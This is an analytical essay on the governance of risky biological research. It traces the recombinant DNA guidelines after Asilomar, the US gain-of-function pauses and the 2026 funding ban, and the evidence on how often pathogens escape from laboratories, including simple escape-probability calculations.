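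In its 1976 draft environmental impact statement, NIH listed general federal regulation and a refusal to fund any recombinant DNA work as alternatives to its guidelines. It conceded that confidence in the guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", since hardly anyone had experience of the hazard.

### Cambridge and Congress

Many people outside science did not accept that judgement. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a new containment laboratory. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board whose members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice Cambridge became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA, with a law that essentially made the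 NIH guidelines compulsory in the city. The guidelines had thus replaced the council's moratorium as well as the scientists' voluntary one.

Congress considered going further. A 1977 proposal would have punished breaches with prison and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an eleven-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, none of which became law. Berg, who had started the debate, was by then travelling the country to argue against them.

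### The loosening

NIH began to relax the rules once the threat of legislation had faded. The main steps were these:

1. In December 1978 it issued a thorough revision, which lowered the required containment for many experiments, exempted some altogether and opened a way to seek exceptions to the prohibitions. It then amended the guidelines about every three months.
2. In January 1980 it moved most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 down to P1 and EK1, the bottom of both scales.
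3. In 1981 it exempted most work with K-12 and with baker's yeast.
4. In April 1982 it removed the list of forbidden experiments. Some of the work on that list, including the cloning of potent toxin genes, now needed case-by-case approval from NIH.

David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. NIH's advisory committee decided against it, so the rules still bound institutions with NIH funding, but they had lost most of their content. In 1976 a biologist needed a P4 laboratory to clone a monkey gene in E. coli K-12, but five years later could usually do the work on an ordinary bench.

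### The polyoma experiments

The best-known attempt to measure the hazard used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn laboratory rodents but does not appear to infect people. Scientists at NIH wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's complete DNA could infect a mouse. Polyoma infects mice very readily, so the test would probably reveal such a danger if it existed.

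To set a baseline, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. An injected dose of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

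In the main experiment the team joined polyoma DNA to a plasmid, put it into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In results published in March 1979, none of these mice became infected. A second series used bacteriophage lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, as the vector. Some preparations in this series, carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, did infect mice when injected, although much less readily than polyoma itself. Most biologists were reassured, because the virus's genes were far less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus itself. A critic could answer that putting the genes into bacteria had also given them a new route into an animal.

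Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, made a more serious charge, about how scientists had planned the test. In the retelling by Grist, an environmental magazine, participants at a planning meeting recognised that known pathogens would make a better test than weakened laboratory bacteria, but chose the weakened bacteria anyway. One participant called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and another wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". Grist adds that even the weakened bacteria gave tumours to some test animals.

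The result still has some value despite the damaging quotations. Most laboratories used K-12 or something weaker, so an experiment with weakened bacteria was relevant to most of the work being done. It provided much less evidence about hardier bacteria, and it did not test the risks from toxin genes or drug resistance.

### Evidence, commerce or fear of legislation

Berg and Singer say that officials started with strict rules and relaxed them in response to accumulating evidence. By 1978 American scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, and Berg later recalled that nothing of serious consequence had happened in several years of such work. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because 250 harmless studies are still compatible with about a 1.2 per cent chance of harm in each.

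Knowledge of how the bacteria behave influenced the first big revision of the rules more than the polyoma experiment did. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. K-12 lacks many of the traits that such a pathogen needs, and one added gene would not supply them all. Participants at a meeting in Ascot, England, reached similarly reassuring conclusions about viral DNA in January 1978. Both meetings took place before the revision in December 1978, but the polyoma results were published about three months after it. NIH staff had run the experiment and may well have known the outcome earlier, but the published results cannot have influenced anyone outside NIH before the revision.

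Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain and gives politics a much larger role. In the book *Molecular Politics*, Wright puts "new evidence" in quotation marks and rejects the view that policy simply followed the facts, because much was still uncertain when the controls fell. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, another critic, stresses the scientists' wish to keep control. He suggests that the organisers of Asilomar declined to publish a dissenting report at length because visible disagreement might have invited outsiders to take over.

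Fear of legislation does not explain very well why NIH relaxed its guidelines, though it fits some of the dates. Congress was most active in 1977 and 1978, when scientists were holding the meetings at which the hazard came to look small, and they used the conclusions to argue against the bills. But while a law was likely, strict guidelines were the scientists' best argument that no law was needed. NIH issued its major revision after the bills had failed and the fear had mostly gone. Fear seems to have influenced which evidence scientists gathered and how they presented it, and as it faded, the revision became politically safe.

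Commercial interest is a better explanation for the later steps than for the earlier ones. It existed before any loosening, since Stanford had already applied for a patent and Genentech had been founded. It became much stronger in 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms and Genentech sold shares to the public. Most of the exemptions followed in 1981 and 1982. Yet the guidelines had never bound companies, and university researchers had their own reasons to want less paperwork and cheaper laboratories. Berg himself thought the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban.

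Lowering the containment levels for K-12 was largely learning, because people had found out more about K-12, even if some had hoped for the answer they got. Removing the prohibitions in 1982 looks more like drift, because the evidence about K-12 did not show that it was safe to release modified organisms outdoors or to clone the most potent toxins. NIH kept a review for the worst of these experiments, which limited the damage a mistake could do.

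### Whether Asilomar deserves its reputation

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government. Grace examined that reputation in 2015 for possible lessons about AI risk and reached a mixed judgement. The moratorium held, the conference produced rules, and general laboratory safety improved, which mattered because biochemists new to the field had been pipetting cultures by mouth. But the feared danger turned out to be almost non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that.

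It is therefore hard to say whether the rules would have worked against a real threat. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also gives an example of how little a partial safeguard can achieve. Suppose an organism would escape about once a month, and precautions halve the chance. The precautions halve the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if its first escape would devastate civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

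Grace also doubts that the conference could have shut down a large part of the field. Many participants mainly wanted to get back to work and keep the government out, and a minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. Several people involved noticed that their colleagues worried about other people's experiments but thought their own were safe. Pollack, who made the telephone call in 1971, admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if the work had been his.

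Critics also object to what the conference left out. Baltimore announced at the opening session that it would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or biological weapons. Krimsky complained that the participants mainly considered experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored commercial uses. The law professor Alexander Capron told them at the time that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio", because that was a decision for society. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the conference's approach lets the people who build a technology decide what the public may debate about it.

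Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer. They are probably right about the conference, which barely reached agreement on laboratory safety and might have reached none on eugenics. But this narrow focus left undecided who should own the technology and what people should use it for, and by the time Congress and city councils took up such questions, universities and companies were already filing patents.

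Grace found the case fairly similar to AI because the risk was new, hard to assess and dangerous to learn about by trial and error. It differed mainly in that many leading biologists shared the concern and the experiments were already possible. Both differences have narrowed since 2015, as AI developers have begun to warn about systems they are already building.

Commercial pressure remains a large difference between the two cases. In 2000 Capron organised a reunion at Asilomar that many of the original organisers attended. As Blue and Hogan recount, the participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had compromised scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI researchers and entrepreneurs nevertheless met at the same conference centre in January 2017 and wrote a set of voluntary principles. In March 2023 the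 Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 meeting, published its call for a six-month pause, slightly shorter than the biologists' 1974 moratorium. The companies it asked to pause were already competing to sell AI systems.

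## Pauses and bans on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

Influenza researchers voluntarily halted their gain-of-function experiments in 2012. Over the next fourteen years, the United States government imposed a funding pause on much the same kind of experiment, followed by a review framework, a stricter framework that never took effect, a suspension, and finally a ban on federal support.

| Step | Trigger | Scope | Exemptions | Length and exit |
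|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt, January 2012 | Two teams made H5N1 bird flu pass between mammals | Experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | Studies of strains from nature | Meant to last 60 days, lasted a year; ended once several governments had set conditions |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | The H5N1 dispute, and accidents at government laboratories | Federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Work that an agency head judged urgent for health or security | No end date; ended in December 2017 with a new review framework |
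| P3CO framework, December 2017 | The end of the pause | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Surveillance and vaccine development | No end date; the 2026 policy replaced it |
| 2024 policy | COVID-19, and concern over American-funded work in Wuhan | Two categories of risky research | Reviewers could approve a project in either category | Due to begin on 6 May 2025; the White House blocked it the day before |
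| Executive order, May 2025 | COVID-19 and a new administration | Federal money for work that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes | NIH refused to consider any | Due to give way to a new policy within 120 days; still in force in late November 2026 |
| Ban, July 2026 | The 2025 order | The same seven outcomes, now including work with a substantial risk of them | Most computational work; private money is out of reach | No end date; officials review it at least every four years |

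### The first two halts

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that H5N1 kills about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, compared with 1.1 per cent for COVID-19 in the United States. Nearly all of the known H5N1 cases were caught from birds. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Critics feared an accident, or that someone else would use the published method to repeat the work.

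The influenza researchers' halt resembled the one of 1974 in that a small group of leading scientists signed it, nobody enforced it, and it covered a narrow type of experiment. But the biologists of 1974 had planned a conference, whereas the influenza researchers were waiting for governments to decide. When they ended the halt in January 2013, they told colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, dates the new American rules to 21 February.

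In 2014, a series of accidents at government laboratories, none involving the ferret experiments, helped persuade the White House to pause funding for gain-of-function research. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects it believed the pause covered. It later clarified some of the letters, and the Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which of 36 initial projects had stopped.

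The most famous project of the period was one the pause did not cover. Researchers funded by an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1, and the modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics thought the pause should have covered this work. Defenders replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the experiment had enhanced nothing. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders. Both readings fit the wording of the pause, which applied to experiments based on what a researcher could reasonably expect them to do.

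### A review that few projects reached

In January 2017, the White House recommended that all federal agencies set up a Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review, but only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, ever did. A funding body such as an NIH institute would identify a proposal likely to involve an enhanced pathogen and refer it to a departmental panel, which could approve it, ask for changes or advise against it.

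By the usual count, only three proposals got that far in the framework's first five years. Supporters of the old rules took this as a sign that little dangerous work was going on and that existing oversight could handle it. Critics thought it showed that the funders, who decided what to refer, were not referring much. The count cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not include proposals that the funders considered but did not refer.

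There is better evidence that the definition was too narrow. The framework covered pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The virus that causes COVID-19 then killed millions of people, although it kills only a small fraction of those it infects. In 2022, the government's biosecurity advisers proposed also reviewing work on pathogens with lower fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). This was learning in the strict sense, since the pandemic had shown how much harm a fairly mild but very contagious virus could do, wherever it came from.

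The 2024 policy took up the idea. It applied to pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease", and required review of any project that made such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity. A second category covered a wider range of work whose results someone might misuse. The policy was still narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it much clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

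Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, and many did. It was the field's most developed attempt at containment, but it was never put into practice, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### The suspension of 2025

The White House's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, blamed the previous administration for "insufficient levels of oversight" and for paying for research in China. It gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took 441 days.

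NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research within two days of the order. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end support for such work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. The order allowed agency heads to make exceptions if they reported them, but NIH refused to consider any requests. Grant holders had twelve days, until 30 June, to search their own projects for any such research NIH had missed.

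The suspension affected tuberculosis research most. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 suspended. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or help it evade detection. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics or hide from the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

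Tuberculosis kills well over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH's own reviewers apparently recognized this. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, the agency's deputy director, flagged nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies for possible suspension even though those reviewers had judged them safe. Memoli also flagged another 172 awards, on all subjects.

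### Seven outcomes

The policy of July 2026 keeps the order's list of outcomes with small changes. The full list in the U.S. Government text runs as follows:

1. The agent does more harm. This includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.
2. It disrupts a useful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
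4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It infects new hosts or new tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again, such as the influenza virus of 1918.

The 2025 order covered only work that sought or achieved such an outcome, not work that merely risked one, and its sixth item mentioned only people. The new policy also stops regulating by a fixed list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the replacement as an approach based on the potential consequences of research. This approach can cover a previously unknown virus, which a list would miss, but it is less clear than a list because every case has to be argued.

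Since 2012, federal policy had used nearly the same seven outcomes to select experiments for extra review, but only experiments involving fifteen especially dangerous agents and toxins. That history explains much of the trouble with tuberculosis. A list used to select projects for review should be broad, because review only delays the harmless ones. When officials use the same list to define a ban, and no longer limit it to the fifteen agents and toxins, any harmless project on it may lose its funding.

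The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", a condition that keeps it from covering most of microbiology. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, losses of trade in an important farm commodity, and an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous if it gets out. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefit of possible medical countermeasures against the harm. A project's potential benefits can therefore help keep it outside the definition, which is unusual for a prohibition.

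Whether work is banned or reviewed also depends on how likely a listed outcome is. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of one. Work that only has the potential for one can go to review, and the policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts. If experts would think the outcome possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no special review. Because the policy does not define "substantial", a researcher whose experiment has, say, a one in ten chance of producing a more transmissible virus cannot tell from the text whether it needs review or is banned.

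The policy bars federal funding for work that meets its definition, whatever the safeguards, so doing the work in a BSL-4 laboratory instead of a BSL-3 one doesn't make it eligible. Even for a borderline project, the risk mitigation plan has to change the experiment itself, and the policy states that it is not a plan for carrying out dangerous research safely. NIH's draft biosafety rules from the following month, however, still set a required containment level for influenza viruses with genes from the 1918 strain. Biologists may therefore need the containment rules for work that the government will no longer pay them to start.

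### Attestation, review and audit

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the scientist's answer is yes or maybe, an institutional committee of at least five people without conflicts of interest helps weigh the risks and benefits. The full assessment and the plan then go to a single national review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. Agencies can ask for a 30-day review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.

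The government calls this body an independent third party. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their names will be public. But the funding agencies set it up, and they make the final decision after hearing its advice. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, had pointed out that independent oversight outside the funding department would need an act of Congress. The new body is a clear improvement on P3CO, under which the funder alone decided what anyone else would see, but it is less independent than the government's description suggests.

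Most scientists will attest that their work is not dangerous. Agencies must check these attestations for mistakes, and the review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of them each year, so it could audit none and still comply. Even at the maximum, three out of four false attestations would escape the audit. At that rate, a scientist who filed one false attestation a year for five years would have about a 24 per cent chance of never being audited (0.75⁵).

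The penalties partly make up for the low odds. An offender can lose current funding immediately and all federal life-science funding for up to five years, and officials may treat a scientist's breach as the institution's. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses.

Scientists acting in good faith can break the rules too. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists can be punished for failing to recognise such a result as well as for failing to report it. The immunologist and biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall objects that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. A careful scientist might respond by declaring more projects as borderline,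 but it is easier to work on something else.

### Private money and computer models

The ban applies only to people who want federal grants, and stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action", according to a footnote in the policy. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money and propose any legislation needed. More than a year after the order, the footnote still leaves the matter for a working group to explore.

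The gap is large. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The policy still influences some of this research. A university with federal life-science funding must review all its projects, whoever funds them, and report dangerous or borderline privately funded ones to its main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages but does not require the university to stop the dangerous ones. A company with no federal funding does not have to report, though ignoring the policy "may affect future eligibility" for grants and contracts. Its laboratories must still follow the select agent rules where these apply.

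The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Someone may therefore train or use a model to design a new pathogen and keep federal support. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. One argument for this exemption is that a design cannot infect anyone by itself, but the policy counts dangerous information among the harms it is meant to prevent, and designing a pathogen may be harder than making it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

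### The missing guidance

Scientists cannot apply the policy until their funders explain how, and the text gives two deadlines for that. One passage allows agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, and another tells them to issue guidance to institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. In July, NIH used the shorter figure in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and CIDRAP also expected the policy to start in mid-November in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some later accounts give slightly later deadlines because the government published the policy eight days after the date on it.

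On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, still did not include NIH's guidance, though it had NIH notices from 13 and 16 November. NIH was a week late under the shorter deadline but had almost two months left under the longer one.

The delay matters most to people whose work has already stopped. Under NIH's July notice, the 2025 suspension ends only when the guidance is out and the review body exists. Officials must then decide under the new policy whether each flagged project is allowed before it can restart. Scientists who lost their funding in the summer of 2025 have waited well over a year to learn whether their work is forbidden.

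### The case for the ban

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, makes the most direct argument for the ban. When NIH announced the policy, it acknowledged that work with biological agents can carry "inherent risk" even with strong safeguards. An accident with an ordinary pathogen mostly endangers the people in the laboratory and those around them, but an accident with an enhanced one could endanger everybody, including people in countries that had no say in the experiment and will get little from it. The likelihood of such an escape is disputed, partly because no single body collects accident reports. A supporter of the ban can answer that not knowing the odds is a poor reason to run the experiment.

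Critics also question the benefits of the research, arguing that it has not led to vaccines or drugs and that there are safer ways to gain the same knowledge. The alternatives they cite include computer modelling, vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, and faster vaccine manufacture. Few experiments with enhanced pathogens would easily meet a common ethical standard, reported by the Congressional Research Service, that accepts them only if no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health.

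Bhattacharya also complains that funders used to judge the risks of research they were funding themselves, and the P3CO record partly supports him. In an article quoted by Nextgov, he set out three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must all answer for what they report. The U.S. Government adds that one clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective ones. Scientists had also complained that the older policies overlapped.

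Supporters also deny that the policy threatens medicine, since it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism. Bhattacharya, quoted in an editorial by the government broadcaster VOA, says the "overwhelming majority of biomedical research" brings enormous benefits and that the framework reserves its strictest scrutiny for extraordinary risks. The government hopes other countries will also stop dangerous gain-of-function research, which it could hardly have asked them to do while funding such research itself.

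This case is strong for a respiratory virus that someone has made more contagious but much weaker for a drug-resistant strain of a slow bacterium, and the policy's wording covers both.

### Objections

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports oversight but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high and the line between banned and borderline work is ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" against disease. This is the argument for containment. ASM's members do this research, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome, though they also know best what the work involves.

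The case for gain-of-function research is that it helps health officials prepare for new viruses. Influenza viruses change constantly, and experiments can show which mutations would let one spread among people. Officials can then look for those mutations in samples from birds and decide which vaccines to stockpile. One virologist quoted by the Congressional Research Service described the choice as either waiting for a new virus and then fighting it, or preparing for it in advance.

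Gronvall is harsher than ASM. She told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious disease. The full article, which 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, lends her fear some support. About half of the 40 projects still on hold concern tuberculosis. Others study the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and do not use pathogens directly. NIH has suspended at least several more studies since the first group.

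Lipsitch's view is harder to dismiss because he wanted stricter rules. After the 2025 order he was cautiously supportive, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. He told Reardon that the 2026 policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry it out. The 2024 policy, which he had graded A minus, also left reviewers a lot of discretion. But a reviewer who misjudges a harmless project can now end it, instead of delaying it as would have happened under the 2024 policy.

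Any definition of gain-of-function research will misclassify some projects. The Congressional Research Service explains that a broad definition covers work that worries nobody, while a narrow one has little effect and gives researchers a reason to describe their projects so that they fall outside it. It also warns that a ban on funding may push the work abroad or into private companies. The P3CO framework was probably too narrow, and the 2025 suspension was certainly too broad, at least for tuberculosis research. Case-by-case review can reduce both errors, which is presumably why the ban includes a review body.

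### Why the rules kept changing

Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that American policy on biosafety and biosecurity had been evolving as threats emerged. That fits some of the changes, since the 2014 pause followed laboratory accidents and the wider definition of 2024 followed a pandemic. It fits the order of May 2025 less well. The main development in the year before the order was a December 2024 report by the majority on a House subcommittee, which concluded that COVID-19 had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The subcommittee's minority found a natural origin equally possible. There was no new evidence about the risks of tuberculosis research. The rules for that field became stricter anyway, and the election of a new president explains the change better than the evidence does.

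Two of the temporary halts also lasted longer than planned, and the third had no deadline. The influenza researchers planned to stop for two months and stopped for twelve. The 2014 pause, which had no deadline, lasted more than three years. The 2025 suspension has already run several times longer than the 120 days in the order. In each case researchers were waiting for officials to write new rules, and the officials had little reason to hurry once the risky work had stopped.

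Neither containment nor prohibition looks stable on this record. P3CO lasted longest, about seven and a half years from the framework's publication to the executive order, but it stopped almost no research, so few people had reason to oppose it. The ban is too recent to judge. Its supporters' case that it will last is stronger than it might seem, because a later president who lifted it would have to defend paying for research that the government had officially called too dangerous to do anywhere.

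The legal basis probably matters more than the choice of strategy. Every step since 2014 has been an executive policy, which the next administration could replace without anyone's approval. The select agent rules rest on a 2002 statute and have stayed in force through every change of president since. Members of Congress have introduced bills to ban funding for gain-of-function research, or to create a review board that could refuse funding, but none had become law by July 2025.

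## How often pathogens escape from laboratories

Estimates of how often pathogens escape come from lists of known accidents, which differ in what they count. A worker may touch or breathe in an organism without becoming infected. A worker who does become infected has a laboratory-acquired infection. The organism escapes if that worker goes home infected, or if it gets out another way, such as through a drain or in a parcel. An outbreak starts only if it then spreads among people or animals outside.

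### What the datasets count

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, based on a search of medical journals and online incident databases. Meningococcal bacteria caused three of the deaths, plague caused two, and Ebola, salmonella and mad cow disease caused one each. The paper also reports 16 escapes, including three each of anthrax, SARS and polio. Its definition of an escape covers some releases that stay inside the laboratory, so some of the 16 may not have reached the outside world.

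We can learn little from these totals about laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused 154 of the 309 infections. Of those, 109 came from a single outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones, across 38 American states. Only three infections involved an agent in risk group 4. The United States accounts for 77 per cent of the cases, probably because Americans report them more often.

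Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural error, meaning a known or suspected breach of safety procedures, such as careless hand-washing or using the wrong protective equipment. Without the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases, which dominate this figure too, the share falls to about 41 per cent.

Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, found that human error caused 79 per cent of 749 incidents reported to the Federal Select Agent Program and 67 per cent of 128 reported to NIH. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 69.3 per cent from Blacksell and colleagues, because most of the incidents infected nobody and because Klotz counts needle injuries, spills and animal bites as human error, while Blacksell and colleagues list them separately. Under Klotz's definition, the 69.3 per cent would rise to about 86 per cent.

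Some of these errors are hard to foresee. In one NIH report, a researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a wrench, which jumped and knocked a plate of cultures onto the bench. Other errors have cheap remedies, such as using blunt plastic needles to transfer liquids. People still make mistakes at higher biosafety levels, though the added containment may keep the pathogen inside the building.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving organisms that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The list includes deliberate attacks, such as the American anthrax letters of 2001, and accidents in weapons programmes, such as the Soviet anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979. It also includes incidents that harmed nobody, such as the distribution in 2004 and 2005 of test samples containing H2N2 to thousands of laboratories.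 H2N2 is an influenza virus that caused a pandemic in 1957 and no longer circulates in people. The search was not systematic, and the table has slips, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium. Dividing 71 by the number of years would therefore not give a rate of escapes.

The Federal Select Agent Program received reports of 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts in 2024. It counts any exposure of a worker as a release, so a bite from an infected mouse can count even if the worker stays healthy. Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases. The other 190 reports came from unregistered institutions, such as clinical laboratories that discover a select agent in a patient's sample. Occupational health staff monitored or treated 945 people, and none of the releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and in the other case the institution found the missing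 material.

According to the programme, since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or caused any reported illness among the general public. This is a good record, but the statement does not rule out illness among the workers. It also does not cover exempt strains, such as the weakened plague strain that Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, had worked with before he died of plague in 2009.

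### Why published counts are a floor

Nearly everyone who could report a laboratory accident has a reason not to. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers expect blame, laboratories may lose funding and governments worry about their reputations. They call their own list of accidents, at best, a considerable underestimate of the American rate, and think it may miss an even larger share in other countries.

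Lists of laboratory incidents can omit many that other sources record. A 2019 review of the medical literature had found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 incidents. The Sunshine Project, a group that obtained accident records under freedom-of-information law, found many incidents that are missing from the select agent programme's reports for the same years. Those reports also omit incidents that had become public in other ways. If two thorough lists of the same events overlap very little, many events are probably on neither. But these lists differ in scope, so the total cannot be reliably estimated from their overlap.

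Investigators who ask laboratories directly learn of far more infections. Blacksell and colleagues describe a 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories that identified 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. That is more than four times the number their own review found worldwide for the years since 2000. Laboratory work was more dangerous in 1951, when people still pipetted by mouth, but asking laboratories directly probably explains part of the gap.

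Some infections are never noticed, or are noticed too late to trace. In eight of the 11 infections Klotz examined in the NIH reports, neither the worker nor the institution knew how the infection had happened.

Pathogens can also escape when scientists fail to inactivate them before moving them to a lower biosafety level, where the safeguards are weaker than a live pathogen needs. These failures are poorly recorded because people believe the material is dead. An American military laboratory made this mistake and sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found 11 such failures besides ten that the select agent programme had already identified. According to Klotz, nobody routinely collected data on these failures as of 2019.

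### The chance of at least one escape

A laboratory that is very unlikely to leak in any one year can still contribute to a large risk if many laboratories do the same work for a long time. Let *p* be the chance that one laboratory has an escape in one year. The chance that it gets through the year without one is 1 − *p*. If escapes are independent, we can multiply this number by itself once for every laboratory and every year. The chance that *N* laboratories all get through *Y* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*NY*), so the chance of at least one escape is:

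1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NY*)

For a given *p*, the risk depends only on the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years, so ten laboratories working for ten years run the same risk as one hundred laboratories working for one year. When this risk is small, it is roughly *p* times the number of laboratory-years.

In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied the formula to experiments that make bird flu spread through the air between mammals. They calculated *p* from a federal report on select agent laboratories for 2004 to 2010. An average of 292 laboratories operated during those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. The report recorded four infections that nobody had detected or reported at the time. Klotz and Sylvester assumed that each infected worker had left the building, and counted each case as an escape.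 Four escapes in 2,044 laboratory-years gives a *p* of about 0.002, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years is 18 per cent.

They also calculated a worst case from the Department of Homeland Security's first estimate for a planned federal laboratory in Kansas that would study foot-and-mouth disease. The department estimated the chance of a release that caused an infection at about 70 per cent over the laboratory's 50-year life, or 2.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such release from ten laboratories over ten years rises to 91 per cent.

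The department later cut its 50-year estimate from about 70 per cent to 0.11 per cent. The National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, had thought the first estimate might be far too low. It criticized the second for relying on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates", underestimating how much infectious material could get out, and mishandling how failures depend on one another. One mistake may defeat several safeguards at once, as with the physical and biological barriers of the 1976 guidelines.

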